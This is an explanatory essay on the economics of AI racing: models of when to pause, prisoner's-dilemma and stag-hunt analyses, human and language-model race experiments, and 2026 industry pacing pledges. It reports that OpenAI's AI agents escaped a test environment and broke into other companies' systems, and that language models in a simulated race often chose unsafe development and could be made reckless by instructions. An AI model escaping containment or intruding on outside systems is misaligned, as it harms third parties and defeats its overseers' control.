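In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asked how long society should use an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, another year of using the AI therefore brings an expected loss equivalent to 6 percent of consumption. This is less than the 10 percent gain, so society should continue. If the risk is 2 percent, the loss is 12 percent and society should stop immediately.

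As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. If AI carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, they should stop developing it once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount of satisfaction, they should continue for 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times higher and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. If satisfaction has an upper limit, people may soon have too little left to gain to justify the risk. In one such case, they should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

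Jones invented the 1 and 2 percent risks for illustration, so his results show only how much depends on the assumptions. He also found that if AI helps people live longer, even those with little use for more money may accept a large risk, because they would be risking years of life to gain more of them. The case for developing AI quickly is therefore much stronger if it cures diseases than if it only makes people richer.

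In Jones's basic model, waiting doesn't make AI any safer. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extends this model and calculates the best length of a pause. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in the code and showed that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

### Speeding up, going gradually or pausing

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, can point out that delay is certain to do harm, while a catastrophe may never happen. Andreessen bases his charge that slowing AI is a form of murder on this harm. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to lose by waiting, so a policy that gives priority to the worst-off should favor speed more than one that treats everyone's gains equally.

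A badly run pause could also increase the danger. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that work might move to less careful countries or secret military projects. If better chips kept accumulating during the pause, progress could be more abrupt afterward. A temporary ban might also become permanent. But faster development would save many lives only if AI improved medicine quickly, and Bostrom acknowledges that new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most patients.

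Gradualists want to use AI while learning about its dangers. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) found that the best policy is to adopt a transformative technology slowly at first and faster later, as society learns how risky it is. In a simplified example, a new AI system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and bringing society gains of 10 a year for ten years, and a 20 percent chance of bringing no gains and doing permanent damage of 100. Deploying it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. Testing it for a year first would give up a year of gains, but if the tests showed whether the system was dangerous, society could deploy it only if it was safe, for an expected value of 0.8 × 90 = 72. Immediate deployment is better only if the chance of danger is below about 9 percent.

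*Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that the faster a technology's abilities grow, the more slowly it is best to adopt it, if the possible damage is large and proportional to those abilities. A single rule for the whole economy is generally not enough, because the damage differs between uses. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the researchers favored combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions in particular sectors. Society could then adopt AI quickly for translation, for example, and slowly for running power stations.

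Gradualists also have to decide when to slow down. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. Researchers could use that time to test the actual system instead of guessing what it will be like. But a very capable system might be dangerous even before its release. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that neither an early nor a late pause is always better. Early findings protect people for longer but may not apply to later models, while stronger models may make safety research more productive.

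People who want a pause now can argue that moving too fast is the worse mistake, because a society may never recover from it. If a society waits too long, many people will die in the meantime, but it can still build AI. Moving too fast also endangers billions of people who never agreed to the risk. For these reasons, some advocates want governments to stop the development of superintelligence by treaty until they know how to control it. However, a pause helps only if the risk falls during that time.

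The answer probably depends on the kind of AI work. When a tool's failures are limited and reversible, *h* is small, and the evidence on innovation suggests that society would gain from more effort. This probably applies to much of the work on medical imaging, translation and making existing models cheaper. For work that makes the most capable models more powerful, even a small added chance of catastrophe can outweigh the users' gains, and arriving first is worth less when rivals are close behind. Unless delay would do almost nothing to reduce the risk, companies probably have too strong an incentive to hurry this work. An engineer who wants to help society could reasonably work longer hours on a cancer-screening tool but refuse to do so on a company's next flagship model.

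### The unilateralist's curse

Even companies that care only about society's good may release AI too early if each can act alone. Suppose that the advance in the opening example has a true *h* of 40, so society would lose 5 from its release. Five companies have each developed it and estimate *h* at 20, 36, 42, 48 and 54, which average to the true value. Four of them correctly conclude that society would lose, and hold back. The company that estimated 20 believes that society would gain 15, so it releases the advance despite the others' caution.

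Bostrom and fellow philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, whether it happens depends on the judgment of the most optimistic person. The problem grows with the number of people who can act. If each company has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmful release for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 41 percent with five companies and 65 percent with ten. These figures assume that the companies err independently. Companies that read the same research will often be right or wrong together, which weakens the curse. But the prospect of profit could make all of them more optimistic.

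*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) describes how one project made such a judgment for the whole world. Before the first atomic bomb test, some American physicists feared that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would not proceed if the chance was more than about three in a million. Calculations put it slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn objects that nobody could know the chance so precisely, because the real danger was that the physicists had chosen the wrong model. In a later hydrogen bomb test, the explosion was two and a half times as large as the designers had calculated, because they had misjudged how one ingredient would behave.

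One remedy is for the companies to share their estimates and follow the middle one. In the example, the middle estimate is 42, so no company would release the advance. If every company had to agree, the most pessimistic one could block beneficial advances. Following the middle estimate avoids both problems, but the most optimistic company has to give up an advance it believes would help people, as well as the $20 billion it expected to earn.

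## Why do AI companies race, and is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

AI companies that agree about the danger may still race, because each one's best choice can depend on what its rivals do. People often call this a prisoner's dilemma. If it is one, a promise to slow down needs enforcement, because each company gains by breaking it whatever the others do. If the race is a stag hunt instead, each company will want to keep the promise as long as it trusts the others to keep theirs.

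### A game for two companies

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, used a simple game to work out when the description fits. Two companies each decide whether to launch recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one still. Launching brings a company a benefit of 1. Each launch also does an expected harm of *r* to both companies. A company's result depends on *r* and on who launches:

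| Who launches | *r* = 1/4 | *r* = 3/4 | *r* = 3/2 | *r* = 3/2, second launch adds no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |
| Only this company | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Only the other | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three columns the harms add up, so launching changes a company's result by 1 − *r* whatever the other company does. If *r* is below 1, launching is the dominant strategy. When both launch, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is negative if *r* is above 1/2. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. Below 1/2, both companies gain when both launch. Above 1, launching is irrational even for a company acting alone, because it hurts that company more than it helps.

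The gains and losses here are only those of the two companies. If *r* is 1/4, both are happy with the outcome, but a launch that also harms billions of other people could still be terrible for society.

The last column is based on the opposite assumption about how the harms combine, namely that this kind of AI either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second launch then adds no danger. With *r* at 3/2, the game is a stag hunt, in which a company should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, but might as well launch and get the benefit if it expects its rival to launch.

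Conitzer compares the race to two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if the house is flammable, one candle will burn it down. A tenant living there alone would never light one, but a tenant who knows the other will light candles anyway gains nothing by sitting in the dark. Both could leave the candles unlit, and Conitzer's best explanation for why they don't is habit. They used to light tiny candles that were harmless, and when the shop began to sell only large ones, each still expected the other to keep lighting them. AI companies have likewise become used to everyone pushing ahead.

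The truth probably lies between the two assumptions. If the second launch adds a fraction *k* of the harm done by the first, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *r* is between 1/(1 + *k*) and 1, and a stag hunt when *r* is between 1 and 1/*k*. When *k* is 1/2, for example, the prisoner's dilemma covers *r* from 2/3 to 1, and the stag hunt covers *r* from 1 to 2. As the dangers overlap more, *k* falls, which shrinks the prisoner's dilemma range and widens the stag hunt range. Extinction can happen only once, so people who fear it most have good reason to see the race as a stag hunt.

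### How likely does disaster have to be?

A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. Two sides can each try to build a superintelligence. The winner gains *W* and the loser loses the same amount. With probability *q*, however, the winner loses control of its AI, which costs both sides *D*. If only one side builds, it expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, compared with 0 if neither does. Building alone is therefore worse than a mutual pause once

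*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

The race is a stag hunt above that threshold and a prisoner's dilemma below it. The threshold is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent for a civilization-scale catastrophe could therefore put his company on either side of the threshold, depending on how much he thinks it would gain by winning.

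The formula doesn't include how bad it is to lose to a rival, so a company that dreads defeat still has no reason to build when it is sure its rival won't. But the more a company fears defeat, the more confident it must be that its rival will pause before it does so itself. Suppose that *q* is 20 percent and disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. A company should pause if it thinks its rival has more than a 44 percent chance of pausing. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, that chance would have to be more than 62 percent. Even if the race is a stag hunt, cooperation may fail because two companies that would both be glad to pause may not trust each other enough to do it.

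Both models also treat the rival's choice as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) If a company's racing makes its rival race, slowing down may be in its interest even where racing would be the better choice in a one-time game.

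### More than two companies

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team's enmity *e* measures how much it minds a rival's success. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it finds a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

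If nobody knows how skilled anyone is, a team that cuts its safety slightly gains *es*/*μ* for each unit it cuts, through better odds of winning. It loses 1/*n*, the chance that it would have won anyway and now has a more dangerous AI. The two are equal when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or the teams choose full safety if that comes to more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and face a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 80 percent, because each is less likely to win and so worries less about the safety of its own AI. Halving the enmity would remove the danger entirely for two teams and reduce it to 60 percent for five.

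If the same two teams know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. A team that knows it is only slightly ahead has to cut safety to stay there, while a team that doesn't know its position has less reason to take risks. This is a problem for anyone who wants companies to be open about their progress. More teams do not always increase the danger. When each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make it more likely that a very skilled one wins, and such a team has little need to cut safety.

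Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, asked how companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. They found that when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more companies, the industry spends more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Once the number of companies passes a critical point, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for them, but they keep racing.

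A company may have reason to keep racing toward something it expects to be harmful, because leaving the race may be worse for it. Suppose that ten companies compete for a prize worth 100 and that each would lose 500 in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if all ten race and 29 percent if one drops out. The expected value for a company is 0.7 × 0.1 × 100 − 0.3 × 500 = −143 if it stays and −0.29 × 500 = −145 if it leaves. It therefore stays, even though all ten would be better off without a race.

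This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn the public about AI while spending billions on it. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, as Bueno de Mesquita points out in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), where he is dean. A rule that binds everyone relieves each company of the pressure to keep up. The model doesn't show that any particular executive is sincere, since a company could also want rules because they burden its smaller rivals.

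Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer companies than the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because the companies spend some of the extra resources on safety. In that case, a government that restricts chips could make AGI less safe. Above the critical number, extra resources make AGI less safe.

These models suggest that competition between a few companies is better than competition between many, but that depends on how the danger arises. In Polborn's earlier model, disaster occurs if activity passes an unknown threshold. The main danger there comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the race less reckless. The most reckless player also determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium, so replacing one careless company could matter more than reducing the number of companies.

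### The prize and the shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, distinguishes two reasons why companies go faster than would be best for them as a group. One is the contest for commercial leadership. The other is the hazard externality, the added risk of catastrophe that a fast developer imposes on others and does not take into account.

The model follows three companies through a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes a constant share of its computing power to making its AI more capable, another 5 percent to safety research, and the rest to customers. Slower progress gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also keeps the companies at each dangerous level for longer. With Gan's numbers, the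 first effect is usually larger, so delay usually makes the companies safer.

A catastrophe at any of the three companies ruins all of them. Otherwise, the winner of the contest gets half of the industry's final value, and the companies split the other half equally. A company one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all are level.

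Suppose one more month of delay by all three companies would raise each one's expected value by 3 percent by improving the chance of survival. The delay lowers that value by only 0.25 percent, because money is worth slightly less when it arrives later. A rule that bound all three would therefore add the month. A company that waits alone makes only one of the three AI systems safer, so it gains 1 percent. It loses the same 0.25 percent from the delay, plus 2.5 percent because its rivals are now more likely to win. It therefore doesn't wait, even though its delay would also have gained each rival 1 percent through greater safety.

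For a racing company to accept the month, a delay by everyone would have to be worth at least 8.25 percent. This is 33 times the 0.25 percent that is enough under a common rule. The difference has a large effect on the pace:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
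| Racing, but each counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Three companies with no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which multiplies it by almost 2,900 over 69 months. At the end of that period, even a research share of 0.06 percent is more computing power than a company's entire stock at the beginning.

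The contest's share of the racing depends on which force one removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction under the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first cuts it to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, were three times as large.

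Is this a prisoner's dilemma? Gan's companies can choose any research share, but the comparison is easier if each has only two options, the racing pace of 18 months and the common rule's 69. Gan's payoff formula then gives these results for one company, on a scale where each gets 100 if all three race:

| Number of rivals racing | Result of going slowly | Result of racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 332 | 469 |
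| 1 | 113 | 193 |
| 2 | 71 | 100 |

Racing is better in every row, yet each company gets more than three times as much when all three go slowly as when all three race. With these numbers, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, like the token game. This assumes that each company adds a separate third of the danger. If their dangers overlapped almost completely, as in the flammable house, the race could be a stag hunt.

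### How far to trust the 18 and 69 months

Gan took the assumptions of 18 months and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain a race at that speed if the rest of the scenario were true, not how fiercely real companies compete.

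The 69-month figure is calculated, but it depends on the same inputs and is optimal only for the companies. It leaves out users' gains, which would favor more speed, and deaths outside the industry, which would favor less.

The explanation for racing also changes if the risk is lower. When Gan assumed a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule reduced it to 4 percent. Removing the contest accounted for 69 percent of that reduction if done first and 20 percent if done second, an average of 44 percent, so the hazard externality mattered slightly more. Below a risk of about 12 percent, impatience and the hazard externality would make companies race faster than Gan assumed even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, although those figures are not specific to a rapid takeoff like this one. If they are right, this model does not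 show that the contest is the main cause of racing.

The comparison between a common rule and other remedies holds up better, because the direction of the effects depends less on the exact numbers.

### Open research and restraint by one company

If companies published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead and the contest would end. In Gan's model, this would also end the hazard externality. Each company's research would speed up all three companies, so each would weigh the danger against the time saved in the same proportion as the industry as a whole. The companies would slow to the pace of the common rule without being ordered to.

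Real publication would fall short of this. A company that releases a finding six months late keeps a six-month lead, which restores part of the race. Companies can also keep their best research private. Foreign rivals and criminals could read whatever the companies published. The model leaves out foreign rivals, and the only danger it covers is AI escaping its developers' control, so it also leaves out criminal misuse. Open research might slow a race among three companies but help many others join it.

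Restraint by a single company achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three slows to the 0.06 percent share, the others cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would bring. An 18-point drop is still very large, but the company that slows would have only about a 1 percent chance of winning the prize. Restraint here is a public good, and the two rivals would free-ride on it. Each rival's expected result would more than double, while the restrained company's would fall by about a fifth.

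Devoting more computing power to safety lowers the risk of catastrophe, but companies offset part of this by going faster. If all three had to devote 25 percent of their computing power to safety instead of 5, they would put the remaining 75 percent into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Gan likewise concludes that the accord could reduce the danger but would not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

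### How people behave in a simulated race

In these models, companies calculate well and care only about their own results. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They paired volunteers online, asked each to play a company in a technology race, and analyzed the choices of 338 of them.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more, whatever the other player did. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending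 on the group.

This strongly tempts players to cheat a little. If both choose Safe for all nine rounds, each earns 59 points. If one player instead chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and, in the 60 percent group, earns about 103 points on average after allowing for the setback. If both players in that group choose Unsafe every round, each earns only about 27. In the 10 percent group, however, both choosing Unsafe every round earns each about 61, slightly more than if both always choose Safe, so Unsafe choices there may simply be sensible.

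After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. Contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions, players were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

The clearest other pattern was that players copied their opponents. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This resembles the conditional cooperation that economists see in the token game, and it suggests that one company's recklessness could spread to its rivals, and that restraint might too.

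The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant by the usual statistical standard, and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han found all of this in exploratory analysis, so a new experiment would need to confirm it.

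Every player in the study had a rival, so the study can't show how much competition increased their risk-taking. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment covers the contest for the prize but not the danger that one player's recklessness poses to others. If that danger were included, people might be more careful to avoid ruining their opponent, or less careful because their opponent could ruin them anyway.

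### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. Among the seven models, the rate ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5.

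Models and people can have similar averages but play very differently. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, while people's choices varied widely at every level of risk. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 percent, but it did not respond to its opponent's last move as people did.

In additional races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. These results don't support the prediction that more competitors make a race steadily more reckless, but they are not a good test of it, because adding players also changed the payoffs and made the instructions longer.

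It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. The researchers gave a detailed test to another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters, although the game was the same. The seven main models may have understood the game better, but their sensible-looking moves don't prove that they did.

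Instructions affected the models' choices much more than the number of players did. Pham and colleagues told models to act as executives with different tolerances for risk, and moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had made almost no difference. A company that let AI agents set the pace of its research could therefore make them cautious or reckless with a sentence or two, and competition would give it a reason to make them reckless.

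## Can rival developers hold each other to a slower pace?

When one company slows down, its rivals can free-ride on its restraint, and the restraint can also be wasted. If the danger comes from the most advanced AI in existence, whoever built it, a pause by one of two evenly matched companies doesn't reduce the danger while the other keeps going. In that case a slow pace is a weakest-link good, because the fastest company determines the pace of the industry.

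Rivals may still restrain one another without a government if each expects the others to react to what it does. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when profit-maximizing companies would do so.

### A race in which companies can react

In the model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top speed, and determines how advanced AI can be without risking a disaster. Once the better of the two AIs passes that threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. If the companies stop development, the risk remains until safety research catches up.

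Before any disaster, a company with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits at a rate of

exp(α*A* − β*B*).

A year of full-speed development raises a company's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at the smaller rate β. Suppose α is 20 percent and β is 10 percent, safety advances at half the top speed, and the companies discount future profits by 15 percent a year. Suppose also that the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far the AI is above the threshold.

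If both companies race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year until disaster strikes. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow by only 5 percent but the companies face no risk. Measured in years of today's profit, pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 to each company, and racing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + risk):

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which strategies are equilibria |
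|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Racing only |
| 7% | 8.3 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 12% | 5.9 | 10 | Pacing only |

With *g* as the speed of safety research relative to the companies' top speed, racing is the only one of the two equilibria when the risk is below

(1 − *g*)(α − β),

which is 5 percent here. That is the extra growth both companies get by racing together, and they prefer to take the risk as long as it costs them less than that.

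The upper boundary is (1 − *g*)α, or 10 percent. A company slightly ahead of a rival that will never slow down can hold its AI at the safety threshold until the rival catches up. Waiting gives up 10 percentage points of yearly growth but avoids the risk for a while. Above 10 percent, waiting is worthwhile even though the rival won't cooperate, so permanent racing by both is no longer an equilibrium.

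Between the two boundaries, the race is a stag hunt. Both companies would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead slows until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The company that slowed ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. That loss, though small, is enough to keep a profit-maximizing company racing.

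The companies can stay at the better equilibrium if each keeps to the slower pace as long as the other does, and threatens to race forever if the other ever speeds up. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival who races. In the token game, players had to pay to punish a free rider, so each could leave the punishing to others. Here, each company punishes a cheater by acting in its own interest. With more than two companies, the threat is less targeted, because a new race also hurts those that kept to the slower pace.

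Such threats don't work when the risk is low, because the companies would rather race anyway, even if a 3 percent yearly chance of disaster is far too high for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would be more willing to slow down if they counted society's losses as well as their own.

### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety research helps because companies then give up less growth by keeping pace with it. If safety advanced at three-quarters of top speed in the example, the boundaries would fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2.5 and 5 percent. A 3 percent risk would then be high enough for pacing to be an equilibrium, and a 7 percent risk would rule out permanent racing. This gives a government a reason to pay for safety research even if it never regulates speed. Patience also helps if the danger grows as AI gets further ahead of safety, because patient companies care more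 about the larger risks later in a race.

Whether companies would keep to a pause also depends on how far AI has already moved ahead of safety. A company that pauses above the threshold earns no growth and remains in danger until safety catches up. If the companies in the example were level with each other, they would accept a pause of up to about 20 months at a 7 percent risk and almost four years at a 12 percent risk. If safety needed longer than that to catch up, they would prefer to keep racing. Companies may therefore break an agreement two years from now that they would have kept this year.

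Secrecy makes a slower pace harder to enforce. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not learn right away that a company has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden model earns money and creates risk only once the company deploys it. When safety advances at half of top speed and the rival keeps to that pace, a cheater gains half a month of lead for each month it goes unnoticed. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but it can't take back the lead.

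An agreement can survive more secrecy when pacing is much better than racing. In the example, at a risk of 6 percent the companies can keep pacing if the delay is no longer than about two years. At 5.1 percent, barely above the lower boundary, the limit is about ten weeks. Above 10 percent, they can keep pacing however long the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside inspectors who can see unreleased models could help agreements hold by shortening the delay.

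The model's two companies always know where the safety threshold is, but real companies may not agree on one. Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (December 8, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, but disagreed about how to measure that progress and when to slow down. If rivals use different thresholds, one can believe that it is keeping the agreement while the other believes that it is cheating, and their threats could start the race they were meant to prevent.

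### What company leaders proposed in 2026

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI of its time) to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to pause because AI might soon be able to design its own successors, but it did not propose stopping immediately. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake.

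Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead. Quartz reported that Anthropic wanted several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others had stopped. It admitted that this would be difficult, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and whoever secretly continued could take the lead. These conditions, including the temptation to cheat in secret, are close to those in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

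In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, including the AI company Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had paused its training because of the incident. That month, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the American government to help develop tools for slowing down. They noted in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company was under pressure not to slow down alone.

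Amodei set out a fuller plan on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described pacing as taking enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders confirming that this had been done, rather than as a halt to training. His plan had three steps:

- Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that its own employees have. They would check whether it was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.
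- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

The first step addresses secrecy, and Amodei pointed to a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. This step doesn't require anyone to slow down, unlike the second, which no company can take alone.

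Rival leaders responded within hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Hassabis had already proposed an industry body to test frontier models, and rival companies had been discussing a new safety body in private, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). The public statements gave each company reason to think the others might be willing to cooperate, which matters in a stag hunt, but they didn't specify a speed or what cooperation would involve.

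### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Anthropic's Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and xAI's Musk signed for their companies. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

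| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's own controls | Monitor models in training and use for dangerous abilities and behavior, including unintended hacking |
| 2 | An internal team | Check that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the others and make sure that the company fixes any problems |

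The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The accord sets no penalties and creates no new legal requirements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The accord's text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

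The accord also does not cover speed, which is why Gan concluded that it could make AI safer without slowing the race. A company could carry out all four layers in full and still develop AI as fast as it can. The outside auditors are the part of the accord most useful for an agreement on pace, but only if rivals learn what they find. An auditor who reports to the company's own board does not help rivals discover sooner that the company has sped up.

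Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but one that left questions unanswered. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that it lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

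In November, Amodei called for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators. The same month, California released proposals that included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

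Developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia later signed ten voluntary principles for responsible development, named after Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles III had hosted a meeting on AI (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Signing principles is much easier than accepting a limit on development speed, so the growing number of pledges is weak evidence that such a limit is near.

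### Promises that depend on rivals

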